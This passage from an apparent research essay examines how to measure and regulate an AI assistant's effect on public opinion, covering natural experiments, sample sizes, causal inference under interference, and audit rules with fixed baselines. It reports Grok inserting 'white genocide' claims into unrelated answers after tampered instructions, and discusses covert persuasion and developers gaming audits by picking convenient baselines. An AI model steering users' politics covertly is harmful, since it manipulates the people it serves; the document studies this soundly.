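A ban is also a political event. Italians who read about Italy's ban may have changed their minds about privacy, regulation or American technology companies even if they had never used ChatGPT. A poll on any of those subjects would have combined the effect of losing the assistant with the effect of the news.

### The staged release on Change.org

In 2023, the petition website Change.org added a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that drafts a petition from a short description. Users in the United States, Great Britain and Canada got full access ten weeks before users in Australia. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) used this delay for a difference-in-differences analysis of about 277,000 petitions in English. They estimate that once people had access to the tool, they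 used it for more than half of their petitions.

| Outcome | Effect of access | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Median length, in words | +55 | 49 to 62 |
| Reading level, in US school grades | +1.5 | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| Average similarity between petitions | +0.055 | 0.051 to 0.059 |
| Share with a comment within 30 days, in points | −1.1 | −4.1 to 1.9 |
| Share reaching 10 signatures, in points | −4.7 | −7.7 to −1.6 |

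The median petition grew by half, from 110 words. In a sample of petitions, raters scored those written with access to the tool almost one standard deviation higher for both writing quality and persuasiveness. Yet these petitions attracted no more support, and fewer of them reached ten signatures.

The evidence for parallel trends is better here than in most natural experiments. Petitions in the four countries had changed in similar ways before the release, and they did so again once Australia had the tool. A synthetic control that added New Zealand and India gave similar results. An influx of weaker writers doesn't explain the disappointing results, because the number of people writing petitions didn't change, and people who wrote one petition before the release and another after it showed the same pattern.

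Corpus and colleagues suggest three explanations but could not test them. The drafts may have lacked substance, readers may have suspected AI, or people may have put less effort into promoting petitions they hadn't really written. In any case, researchers who measured only the text, or only how persuasive raters found it, would have predicted the wrong result.

Signatures reflect opinion more directly than code does, but they also depend on who sees a petition and whether they bother to sign. The comparison also covers only the built-in tool. Australians could still ask ChatGPT to write a petition, so the study can't show what Change.org would be like without AI.

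### ChatGPT's launch and political comments on Reddit

No published study appears to have used a ban, an outage, a launch or a version change to measure an assistant's effect on people's political beliefs. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It studies comments on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022.

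ChatGPT launched in most countries at once, so the researchers compared the winter after the launch with the previous one. They scored 6.9 million posts and comments by how closely their vocabulary resembled that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. Relative to the year before, liberal and conservative users' comments both moved further toward their own side after the launch. The shift was large enough to move a typical user on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. Comments also became less hostile.

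This design assumes that comments would have changed by the same amount between autumn and winter in both years. But 2022, unlike 2021, had midterm elections in November. The researchers ran several tests, which suggest that neither the elections nor wider trends on Reddit explain the result.

A statistical artefact might. The researchers classified authors as liberal or conservative by their comments from June to November 2021, a period that includes the autumn of the comparison year. Take an author with no political lean whose comments that autumn happened to score +0.02, slightly conservative. By winter the score would probably be back near 0. A year later, the same author would score about 0 in both seasons. Difference-in-differences then gives

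$$(0 - 0) - (0 - 0.02) = +0.02 ,$$

an apparent move to the right by someone who never moved. Authors misclassified as liberal would appear to move left. The error would be largest among people who comment rarely, because a few comments give an unreliable score, and that is where the researchers found the increase in polarization. It could therefore account for at least part of their result.

Even without this problem, the study would measure what people posted, not what they believed. The researchers think people wrote many of the more partisan comments with ChatGPT's help, because comments that looked AI-assisted tended to echo the post they replied to. Someone can post such a comment without becoming more partisan.

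### Outages

An outage affects users regardless of their opinions, which makes it attractive as a natural experiment. Similarly, an outage during homework reduces use for reasons unrelated to students' ability. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, used ChatGPT outages in a study of 113 students on two Dutch programming courses. They concluded that letting ChatGPT solve exercises reduced how much students learned over the course.

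One study of losing access had dozens of graded exercises for each student, but pollsters have nothing similar for opinions. Other research on losing access has focused on work and feelings. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) reports on knowledge workers who gave up chatbots for four days, and *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026) examines Reddit users' reactions to an outage in December 2024.

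Most outages are also too short to affect opinion measurably, except perhaps just before a vote.

### Changes of version

When a company updates an assistant, researchers can compare users' opinions before and after. Like an experiment that compares two versions, this does not measure any influence that the old and new versions have in common.

Some updates change an assistant's political answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested assistants with scripted users who revealed their politics and then asked about abortion. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, adapted its answers to both liberal and conservative users, but Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. An opinion study of that update would need to analyse the two groups separately, because the answers changed noticeably for only one of them.

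Researchers may not know when an assistant's answers changed. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked chatbots twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026 to score 40 decisions by American presidents from −5 to +5. On five days in one week, Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral. At its highest effort setting, its share of zero scores rose from 2.5% or less to 14%. The change ended on the day Anthropic released the next version, and the interface had given no sign of it. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) reports a jump in GPT-4o's answers that matches a known update in early October 2024, and another on 3 September that affected several Claude and GPT models and has no clear explanation.

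Updates can coincide with other changes too. Anthropic released Claude 4.1 about two weeks after announcing a weekly usage limit and three weeks before the limit took effect, according to *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), which studied Reddit users' opinions of the products. Users' questions can also change suddenly. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that political conversations with AI jumped when the result of the 2024 US presidential election was called. Users would have asked a version released that week an unusual set of questions.

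Updates are most useful for research when they reach accounts at different times. In September 2026 the French company Mistral moved its users to a new system in phases. When Vasilyev's account switched, the average size of the chatbot's scores fell from 3.2 to 2.5, and its confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale. So for a couple of weeks, people in the same country were using systems that produced different political judgments. Surveying both groups would have been almost as good as running an experiment if the order of the move had nothing to do with users' politics, but only Mistral knows which accounts moved when.

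### The Grok episode of May 2025

For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions on X. In one example from 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), Grok answered a question about a baseball player's statistics and then discussed attacks on white farmers. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorization at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that the company had reversed the change by the next day.

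The Grok episode had a known starting time and a single political message, both of which researchers want. People who asked Grok about baseball just before the change were probably much like those who asked just after it. With xAI's records and a quick survey, researchers could have compared the two groups' views on South Africa, but there is no sign that anybody did.

The effect on the public would have been much harder to measure. The change reached every country at once, so there was no unaffected place to compare. The median Grok reply gets 44 views, according to *Asking Grok* (2026). Far more people probably heard about the episode from news reports, which presented the claims as a malfunction. A shift in the polls could have come from Grok, from that coverage or from the wider argument about South Africa. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) documents several other rapid revisions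 of Grok's instructions within one week that July.

### How many people a poll would need

Suppose an assistant launches in one country several months before it launches in a similar country, and researchers poll both countries before and after. How many people would they need to survey to detect a 1-point effect on support for a carbon tax?

When opinion is evenly divided, the share in support in a random poll of $n$ people has a variance of $0.25/n$. Difference-in-differences combines four separate polls, and their variances add up:

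$$4 \times \frac{0.25}{n} = \frac{1}{n} .$$

The standard error is the square root of this, $1/\sqrt{n}$. It measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true effect because of chance in who gets polled.

By the usual 5% standard, a result is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that size, half of all studies would fall short by chance. For 80% of studies to succeed, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. Setting the effect at 1 point, or 0.01, gives

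$$0.01 = \frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \left(\frac{2.80}{0.01}\right)^2 = 78{,}400 .$$

The pollsters would need about 78,000 people per country in each wave, or roughly 314,000 interviews in total. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many interviews.

| People per country per wave | Smallest effect detectable in 80% of studies |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.9 points |
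| 10,000 | 2.8 points |
| 19,600 | 2 points |
| 78,400 | 1 point |
| 490,000 | 0.4 points |

An ordinary national poll of 1,000 people could miss an effect of several points. The last row matches the 0.4-point national shift calculated earlier for covert persuasion.

Interviewing the same people in both waves reduces the sample needed, because each person's answers are correlated between waves. With a correlation of 0.8, the pollsters would need only a fifth as many people, or about 16,000 per country. But some people would drop out between waves, and those who stayed might not be typical.

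All these figures assume that no other event shifts opinion in only one of the countries. Australia held a referendum on an Indigenous advisory body on 14 October 2023, during the ten weeks of the Change.org comparison. A study of Australians' political opinions in those weeks would also have picked up the effects of the referendum campaign. Larger polls don't reduce this kind of error. Suppose that changes in support in two similar countries typically differ by 2 points for reasons unrelated to the assistant. Even if pollsters interviewed every adult in both countries, the smallest effect they could reliably detect would be 2.8 × 2 = 5.6 points. To detect a 1-point effect, they would need about 32 such pairs of countries.

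The Italian studies have the same weakness. Their margins of error come from differences between tens of thousands of programmers, but the ban covered only one country, and those margins don't allow for other events that affected all Italian programmers at once. The 2024 paper partly addressed this by repeating its analysis for the week before the ban and for the week before Easter 2022, and found no similar pattern in either.

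Mistral's phased move would have allowed a comparison of accounts within one country. This avoids the problem of national events, because they reach both groups, but it would still miss some of the spillover between the groups.

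## Whether one assistant's effect can be identified at all

Experiments, simulations and natural experiments all leave gaps, so a sceptic could conclude that nobody will ever know how far one assistant has moved a country's opinions. The argument has four premises:

1. A country has one population and one history, and nobody can rerun it.
2. The assistant reaches almost everyone, either directly or through other people.
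3. One person's use can affect other people's opinions in any way whatsoever.
4. Other assistants, newspapers and campaigns change over the same period, partly in reaction to the assistant.

If all four premises are true, even perfect records of everyone's opinions and use of the assistant would not be enough to identify its total effect against a "never launched" baseline. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the sceptic is wrong only if a premise is false or holds for some effects but not others.

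### One population and one history

A company can give one version of its assistant to a random half of a country's towns and another version to the rest, then compare public opinion in the two groups. This works well for measuring the effect of anything the company can still vary. But it can't show how opinion would have differed without the assistant over the last five years, because the company can't go back and withhold it from some towns.

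To fill in those years, researchers would need to understand how opinions change well enough to calculate what they would have been. Climate researchers can do this for the planet's temperature, but opinion-dynamics models lack the record of successful forecasts needed to justify it.

### Exposure that reaches almost everyone

Few products are used by most adults, so this premise depends mostly on indirect exposure, such as conversations with users and articles that journalists drafted with an assistant. The amount of exposure still varies, so researchers could compare places with more and less of it, then extrapolate the trend to zero exposure.

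Suppose support is 53.5% in towns where a random 20% of adults use the assistant, and 54% in towns where 40% do. If support rises in a straight line with use, it would be 53% with no use, and the effect of 40% use would be 1 percentage point. But local newspapers might start repeating the assistant's arguments once 10% of adults use it, raising support by 3 points at once. Support without the assistant would then be 50%, and the effect of 40% use would be 4 points. Both accounts fit the results from the two kinds of town exactly.

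Researchers could find out which account is right only from towns with little or no use of the assistant. They can easily keep a new feature out of some towns, because nobody has it yet, but they can't do the same with an assistant that has been everywhere for years.

### Interference of any form

Five people can be divided into users and non-users of the assistant in 32 ways. If anyone's use can affect anyone's opinion, each person has a potential outcome for each division, which makes 5 × 32 = 160 in total. An experiment reveals only five of these. *Elements of estimation theory for causal effects* (Sussman and Airoldi, 2017) gives the total for $n$ people as $n \times 2^n$.

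Basse and Airoldi (2017) prove in *Limitations of design-based causal inference and A/B testing* that a larger sample doesn't solve this problem. To see why, suppose a coin toss gives the assistant to either Ada or Ben, and researchers want to know how much the pair's average support would differ if both used it rather than neither.

- The researchers will observe opinions when only Ada uses it, or when only Ben does.
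- Whatever formula they apply to the results, its average over the two ways the coin can land depends only on opinions in those two arrangements.
- The effect they want depends only on opinions in the other two arrangements. If interference can take any form, those opinions could be anything.

So no formula gives the right answer on average in every possible case. Tossing a separate coin for each person to decide who gets the assistant hardly helps. Everybody or nobody could then get it, but with 20 people this happens in only about one experiment in 524,000. Without outside information, the only formula that is right on average estimates zero effect in all the other experiments.

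Basse and Airoldi also show that the estimate remains unreliable even if we allow a little bias. On an opinion scale from 0 to 100, every formula has a typical error of at least 35 points for some possible set of opinions, whether the study has a hundred participants or a hundred million.

But "any form" includes absurd cases. *Agnostic Characterization of Interference in Randomized Experiments* (Choi, 2024) gives an example in which people's reactions depend on whether the total number of users is odd or even. No one expects opinions on a carbon tax to work like this, and researchers who rule out such cases can often identify the total effect.

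Researchers may need to know little about who influences whom. Shankar, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *A/B testing under Interference with Partial Network Information*, assume that each contact who uses the assistant adds a fixed amount to a person's support. Researchers then need only a list, for each person, that includes everyone who influences them, such as all the residents of their town. Unnecessary names make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, because the coin toss that decides whether a stranger gets the assistant is unrelated to the person's opinion.

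Missing names bias the estimate. *Causal Inference in Social Platforms Under Approximate Interference Networks* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar method to an experiment with over 50 million users of WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. WeChat's network has hundreds of billions of connections, so its experimenters usually keep only those between users who had certain kinds of contact in the past 28 days. If all the influences are additive and positive, and the missing connections account for at most a tenth of the influence on each person, the estimate is too low by at most a tenth.

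If researchers assume only that influence comes from direct contacts, and not that the influence of different contacts adds up, they can still get an estimate that is right on average. But Basse and Airoldi show that the estimate's error depends on how many contacts people have. In a random network of a million people, the error is small if the average person has one contact or fewer and enormous if the average person has a thousand.

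A stronger sceptical argument concerns people who may affect outcomes throughout the population, whom Manski (2010) calls "leaders" in *Identification of treatment response with social interactions*. He finds that when there are such leaders, random assignment generally can't identify what would happen under a different arrangement. Suppose the leader of a political party drafts speeches with the assistant. Researchers could toss a coin to decide whether the leader gets access, but the whole country would hear the resulting speeches, so there would be no comparison group.

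So the sceptic needs only some influence that reaches everybody at once, which is much more plausible than interference of any form whatsoever.

### What researchers can learn without limiting interference

An experiment can identify the average direct effect even if nobody knows who influences whom. Owusu and Avila Márquez (2026), in *Causal Identification under Interference*, show that the usual comparisons between people with and without a treatment give the average direct effect plus a bias that arises only if a person's own treatment is linked to other people's. Assigning treatment by independent coin tosses removes that link, and therefore the bias, however strong the interference is. *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (2017) finds that such estimates become precise in large experiments as long as the average amount of interference is limited.

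When people decide for themselves whether to use an assistant, friends and colleagues often start together, so a link between their decisions is hard to rule out. Owusu and Avila Márquez measured how much such links could bias an estimate, using a simulation based on Italian data about temporary-agency jobs. The true direct effect of taking an agency job was to raise the chance of later having a permanent contract by 18 percentage points. The estimate was right on average if workers took agency jobs independently of one another, given their recorded characteristics. It was 1.2 points too high when whole postcodes of workers took them together, and 15.8 points too high when a strong regional shock affected everybody's decisions.

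Researchers can also find a minimum number of people whose opinions the assistant affects. In Choi's worked example, applied here to the carbon tax, 50 people chosen at random from a group of 100 get the assistant. Afterwards, 40 of those 50 support the tax, compared with 20 of the 50 who didn't get the assistant.

People whose opinions don't depend on anyone's use of the assistant should be split about evenly between the two groups. The group without the assistant has only 20 supporters, so at most about 20 of the 40 supporters in the group with it can be unaffected. The group with the assistant has only 10 opponents, so at most about 10 of the 30 opponents in the group without it can be unaffected. At most 2 × (20 + 10) = 60 of the 100 people are therefore unaffected, so the assistant affects at least 40, allowing for chance differences between the groups.

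This reasoning requires only the random assignment. But it doesn't show how far average support has moved from the baseline, and it gives no corresponding maximum for the number of people affected. If reactions depended on whether the number of users was odd or even, the assistant could affect all 100 people and produce the same results.

### Other sources that change at the same time

Some of these changes are part of the total effect. If newspapers write more about the carbon tax because the assistant has made their readers curious about it, the articles' influence on opinion is part of the difference between the two worlds. Researchers have to separate the newspapers' influence from the assistant's only if they want to divide responsibility between them.

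If a trial randomly chooses which towns get the assistant, unrelated influences on opinion, such as a hot summer, affect towns with and without it equally on average. Such a trial can therefore identify regional effects. It can't identify the effect of a launch that reached the whole country at once, because no towns without the assistant are left for comparison. A "never launched" baseline also requires knowing how rivals would have behaved. Without this assistant to compete with, another company might have launched one earlier, later or with a different slant.

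### Influence or shared circumstances

In the linear amplification model, the total effect depends on $\gamma$, which is how many points a person's support rises when average support rises by one point. Researchers might hope to estimate $\gamma$ without an experiment by polling many towns and measuring how closely people resemble their neighbours.

Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, calls the obstacle the *reflection problem*. Suppose residents respond only to the average in their own town, $\bar{y}$, and let $c$ stand for everything else that affects that average, such as local fuel prices. As before, mutual influence multiplies this by $1/(1-\gamma)$, so

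$$\bar{y} = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

If a town's average support is 60, its circumstances may explain all of it, with $c$ = 60 and $\gamma$ = 0. Or they may explain only 24 points, which mutual influence amplifies to 24/0.4 = 60, with $\gamma$ = 0.6. A second town at 50 fits either explanation, with $c$ = 50 or $c$ = 20. Adding more towns doesn't show which is right, because each town adds another unknown $c$.

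In a lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), Manski compares this to watching a person and their reflection move at the same moment. Someone who knew nothing about optics couldn't tell which one caused the other to move, however often they watched.

Researchers can solve this problem if they can observe something that affects individuals directly and is more common in some towns than in others. Suppose owning a car lowers a person's support by 10 points, and 20% of adults own one in the first town and 60% in the second. If the towns are otherwise identical and people don't influence one another, average support differs by 0.4 × 10 = 4 points. If people do influence one another, with $\gamma$ = 0.6, the difference is 4/(1 − 0.6) = 10 points. Researchers can find the direct effect by comparing owners with non-owners within a town, and then find $\gamma$ by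 comparing the towns.

Manski's analysis shows that this fails if car ownership is equally common in both towns, because their averages are then the same whatever $\gamma$ is. It also fails if everybody in one town owns a car and nobody in the other does, because there is then no comparison to make within a town. Unmeasured circumstances can make it fail too. Suppose the second town has a car factory that makes all its residents wary of the tax. The 10-point difference could then be 4 points from car ownership and 6 from the factory, with no mutual influence.

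A trial that randomises both towns and users within them makes the same two comparisons, with use of the assistant in place of car ownership. Towns with car factories are as likely to get the assistant as towns without them, so with enough towns such differences average out. The reflection problem is therefore a strong reason to distrust estimates of $\gamma$ from ordinary polls, but not those from randomised trials.

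### Influence or similarity between friends

If researchers know who is friends with whom, they can check whether people's opinions follow their friends' earlier opinions. But friends are often alike before they meet, a tendency sociologists call *homophily*. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, give the example of Ian, who jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey may have inspired him, or they may have become friends on roller-coasters because both enjoy danger.

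Similarity alone can produce a strong appearance of influence. Suppose half of all adults love the outdoors, and that in any year 80% of them support the carbon tax, against 20% of everyone else. People befriend only their own kind and never influence one another. Among people whose friend supported the tax last year, 80% are outdoor types, so this year's support is

$$0.8 \times 80\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 68\% .$$

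Support for the tax is 32% among people whose friend opposed it. The friend's opinion seems to make a difference of 36 points, although its true effect is zero. Researchers might try to correct for this by comparing only people who supported the tax themselves last year, but the gap is still 26 points if each person's answers vary independently from year to year.

Shalizi and Thomas prove that, without further assumptions, no analysis of observational data can separate influence from similarity in an unmeasured trait. They also tested a popular method for separating the two. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, so Joey's past should predict Ian's present better than the reverse. They simulated 5,000 networks of 400 people in which friends had similar hidden traits but no influence on one another. This difference in prediction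 still appeared in about 77% of the networks.

Copying among friends can also look like the effect of a trait. In another of their simulations, people made a choice by tossing a coin and then repeatedly copied a random friend. A fixed trait affected who was friends with whom but had no effect on the choice. After many rounds of copying, the trait came to predict the choice, and the direction of the prediction reversed within a single run. If users of an assistant mostly befriend other users, a gap in support between users and non-users could arise in the same way, even if the assistant had never changed anyone's mind.

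Friends also share surroundings, such as a local newspaper, which *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats as a separate problem. Measuring all the relevant traits and surroundings would solve both problems, but researchers can rarely be sure that they have. Random assignment is more dependable. If a coin toss decides whether Joey gets the assistant, the result is unrelated to his love of danger or his newspaper, so if Ian's opinion differs depending on the toss, Joey's use must have affected it.

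### A range in place of a single number

In his lecture, Manski recommends studying effects that the data can't fix to a single value by starting with the data alone and adding assumptions one at a time, so that everyone can see what each assumption contributes. He warns that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible.

If observed support is 54%, the baseline could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the effect is between 54 − 100 = −46 and 54 − 0 = +54 points. This range is 100 points wide and includes zero, and better polls wouldn't narrow it.

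The linear model can narrow it a great deal. With 40% of adults using the assistant and a direct effect of $b$ points, the total effect is

$$\frac{0.4\,b}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $b$ ranges from 0 to 3.7 points and $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.6, the effect ranges from zero to 0.4 × 3.7/(1 − 0.6) = 3.7 points. The upper limit for $b$ is the upper end of the interval that Velez and colleagues found for eight weeks of covert persuasion. The largest total effect equals the largest direct effect only because the reach, 0.4, happens to equal 1 − 0.6.

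The next table shows how the range depends on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Range of the total effect, in points |
|---|---|
| None | −46 to 54 |
| The assistant lowers nobody's support | 0 to 54 |
| Non-users are unaffected, and 54.6% of users support the tax | −18 to 22 |
| Linear model, $b$ from 0 to 3.7, $\gamma$ anywhere from 0 up to 1 | 0 to 54 |
| Linear model, $b$ at least 0 with no upper limit, $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 54 |
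| Linear model, $b$ from −1.6 to 3.7, $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.6 | −1.6 to 3.7 |
| Linear model, $b$ from 0 to 3.7, $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 3.7 |
| Linear model, $b$ from 0 to 3.7, $\gamma$ = 0 | 0 to 1.5 |

The range narrows mostly because the two upper limits apply together. With only one of them, it still extends to 54 points, because either a very large direct effect or near-total amplification could explain almost all the support. Both limits also depend on the linear model. Without that model, a small gap between users and non-users would be compatible with any total effect, for example if the assistant changed what everyone hears from politicians.

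The lower limit of zero is also an assumption. Using the experiment's whole interval, which began at −1.6, would extend the range to that value. By contrast, the lower limit on $\gamma$ does not affect the range, because a negative $\gamma$ would only shrink the effect towards zero, which the range already includes.

The limit of 3.7 comes from a randomised experiment, but the true value could be higher because the result is subject to chance. The limit of 0.6 is invented. The experiment used a neutral assistant as its baseline, so applying the range to a "never launched" baseline also means assuming that having any assistant at all changes its users' support by no more than 3.7 points.

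With a tolerance of 4 points, the assistant complies anywhere in the range. With a tolerance of 2 points, the answer is uncertain, but a trial could settle it. If the trial showed that $\gamma$ was at most 0.26, the largest possible effect would be 1.48/0.74 = 2 points, and the assistant would comply. A company and its critics could accept the same table and disagree only about $\gamma$, which a trial in random towns could measure, at least for influence within a town.

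### Which designs could identify which effects

The sceptic is right that researchers can't identify the total effect of an assistant that has already spread through the whole country, compared with a world where it never launched. They can put limits on that effect, but the limits depend heavily on assumptions they can't test. The sceptic's argument is much weaker for effects that a company can still create or remove for a random set of people or places.

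| Effect | Design that could identify it | Assumptions required |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of a steered version instead of a neutral one | Assign individual users to the two versions at random | Each person's assignment is independent of everyone else's. Participants resemble the users the rule concerns. |
| Direct effect of access | Give the assistant to a random set of people who don't have it | Each person's assignment is independent of everyone else's. The control group doesn't get the assistant some other way, and researchers know what it uses instead. |
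| Total effect within a region | Choose towns at random, then choose users at random within some of them | Influence stays inside each town. There are enough towns for local events to average out. |
| Removal effect | Withdraw the assistant from random regions for months or years | Influence stays inside each region. People have time to settle on substitutes, and rivals react as they would to a national withdrawal. News of the withdrawal doesn't itself change opinions. |
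| Total effect against "never launched" | Before a launch, release the assistant in a random set of many countries. After a launch everywhere, no known design | For the staged release, influence doesn't cross borders, and the delay is long enough for effects to develop. After a launch everywhere, assumed limits on the direct effect, on mutual influence and on what people would have used instead can give only a range. |

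## Putting a baseline into a rule that can be checked

Nobody can test a rule that says only "the assistant must not shift public opinion by more than 2 points", because the company and its critics could each fill in the missing details to suit themselves. An auditor could test this version:

> During 2027, the assistant must not change the share of adult residents who support the carbon tax by more than 2 percentage points in either direction, compared with a world in which its users had reference version R instead. The national statistics office will measure support with one fixed question in its December survey. The company must estimate the change by giving version R to randomly chosen towns for the whole year. The auditor will assume that influence between towns adds between 0% and 50% to the measured effect. The company complies only if the whole 95% interval stays within 2 points for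 every value in that range.

| What the rule must fix | Choice in this clause | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Population | All adult residents | A 4-point effect on users is only 1.6 points for everyone if 40% use the assistant and influence nobody else. |
| Opinion measure | Share in support on one question | A scale with degrees would also record supporters becoming more committed. |
| Time span | One year, measured in December | A measurement in June could catch effects that fade by winter. |
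| Baseline world | Users have version R | The rest of the clause can stay the same while the verdict changes. |
| Tolerance | 2 points either way | A tolerance of 1 point would turn the pass described below into a fail. |
| Admissible models | Influence between towns adds 0% to 50% | Without a limit on this influence, the effect could be almost any size. |
| Who bears the uncertainty | The company | An imprecise trial counts against the company, not in its favour. |

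Suppose version R is the same assistant without the company's instructions on political topics. A trial with about 140 towns of each kind finds that the deployed version raises support by 0.6 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 1.3. Adding 50% takes the upper end to 1.95, so the company passes.

The rule could use "the company had never released the assistant" in place of "its users had reference version R instead", with nothing else changed. If version R would itself have raised support by 3 points compared with that world, the best estimate for the deployed version would become 3.6 points and the company would fail. The trial can't detect those 3 points, because they are present in both groups of towns. Since the company bears the uncertainty, it would fail even if version R had no effect, unless the rule-maker also admitted a model that put a tight limit on that effect.

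### Three ways to reach a verdict

A regulator could require only the best estimate to stay within the tolerance, or require the whole interval around it to do so, as the clause does. The table gives the chance that an assistant fails each rule when the tolerance is 2 points.

| True effect | Best estimate, standard error 1 point | Best estimate, standard error 0.5 | Whole interval, standard error 1 point | Whole interval, standard error 0.5 |
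|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points (complies) | 5% | under 0.1% | 97% | 4% |
| 1 point (complies) | 16% | 2% | 98% | 48% |
| 3 points (violates) | 84% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In the earlier design with polls in two countries, a standard error of 1 point requires polling 10,000 people per country per wave, and a standard error of 0.5 points requires 40,000. With the smaller polls, a rule based on the best estimate would wrongly fail about one in six assistants that have a 1-point effect and wrongly pass about one in six that have a 3-point effect.

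The whole-interval rule misses almost no violations, but with the smaller polls nearly every assistant fails. The interval is then almost 4 points wide, so it fits between −2 and +2 only if the estimate is very close to zero. Even with the larger polls, about half of the assistants with a 1-point effect would fail. But the rule would give companies a reason to pay for better studies.

If the regulator has to prove a violation by showing that the whole interval lies beyond the tolerance, the incentive reverses, and companies would benefit from keeping data scarce. With a standard error of 1 point, this test would catch only 17% of assistants with a 3-point effect.

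A third approach is to compare the deployed version with a neutral one. A randomised trial can supply the estimate, but the regulator still has to choose how to treat the margin of error. The remaining mistakes come from using the neutral version as the baseline, and a larger trial won't reduce them. An assistant can pass even if it shifts opinion a lot, because the neutral version may shift it by the same amount. If the neutral version lowers support by 3 points and the deployed one leaves it unchanged, the assistant fails even though opinion is where it would have been without either.

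A rule with penalties works best if it compares versions of the assistant and applies its requirement to the whole interval, provided the trial is large. The public should then take a pass as a judgment of what the company added to the neutral version, not of everything the assistant has done.

### Choosing a baseline to suit the result

A developer that is allowed to choose its own baseline can pass easily in several ways. It could compare its assistant with a rival that leans the same way, or with a brief shutdown that leaves people's reading habits in place. It could also compare each update with the version before it. Four updates that each raised support by 1.5 points would all pass, although together they raised it by 6.

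A fixed reference version prevents this, but it goes out of date. A version from 2027 may have no information about a tax reform in 2029, so some of the measured difference would come from the current version's newer information. The auditor could let the company update the reference version's information while keeping its political instructions fixed, although retraining a model can also change the opinions it expresses.

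A critic who wants the assistant to fail could also take the baseline from a launch date when support happened to be unusually low, or test many questions and report only the worst result. If an auditor acts on the best estimate for each question, and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point, an assistant that has changed nothing has a 61% chance of exceeding the 2-point tolerance on at least one of 20 unrelated questions.

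The obvious defence is to fix the baseline, questions and dates before anyone sees the results, and to use the same ones for every company. Publishing estimates against a second baseline would also help, even if only one of the two baselines has legal consequences.

### Auditing a feed against a baseline feed

An auditor can check what a platform shows people instead of measuring their opinions. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2021) proposes a test for rules of the form "the algorithm should behave similarly for these two users". Such a rule might require that left-leaning and right-leaning users get similar medical advice about COVID-19. The auditor needs only *black-box access*, which means submitting the details of invented users and seeing the resulting feeds, without inspecting the code or any real person's data.

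Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, adapt the test to compare a user's filtered feed with a *baseline feed* of content the user has agreed to see. On Twitter, the baseline could be posts from followed accounts in chronological order. They argue that the rule avoids conflict with American free speech law because it doesn't define acceptable content.

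The auditor describes each feed by a few numbers, such as the average political slant of its posts and how much the slant varies. The platform fails if, for any invented user,

$$(\hat\theta_F-\hat\theta_B)^{\top} I\,(\hat\theta_F-\hat\theta_B) \;>\; \frac{2}{m}\,\chi^2_r(1-\alpha).$$

Here $\hat\theta_F$ and $\hat\theta_B$ are the $r$ numbers estimated from the filtered and baseline feeds, and $m$ is the number of posts in each. The matrix $I$, called the Fisher information, measures how precisely those numbers can be estimated from a post. The auditor calculates the left side twice, once with $I$ from each feed. On the right, $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false alarms, and $\chi^2_r(1-\alpha)$ is the standard statistical cut-off for that rate.

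Suppose slant is the only number, its standard deviation is known to be 1 in both feeds, and $\alpha$ is 5%. The test then fails any feed whose average slant differs from the baseline by more than $1.96\sqrt{2/m}$, which is 0.51 for 30 posts.

Cen and colleagues prove that if the two feeds come from the same distribution, an idealised version of the test wrongly fails the platform at most a share $\alpha$ of the time as feeds become long. This guarantee applies to each invented user separately, so an auditor who tests many users has to make $\alpha$ smaller. The proof also assumes that posts are drawn independently, which is only roughly true of real feeds.

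The argument for leaving out opinions is that a platform influences its users' decisions only through what it shows them. If two feeds are statistically indistinguishable, so are the resulting decisions. Cen and Shah add that, under simplifying assumptions, the test protects even the "most gullible user", a hypothetical reader who learns everything that can be learned from the feed and brings no other views to it.

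But the guarantee limits only false alarms, not how often the test misses a real difference. If the filtered feed's average slant is off by 0.3, the test with 30 posts passes it 79% of the time. A platform could therefore give millions of users the same small push and usually pass, though it would almost certainly fail a test with 1,000 posts per feed. Uncertainty works against the auditor here, the opposite of what happens under the example clause, so a regulator should set a minimum number of posts.

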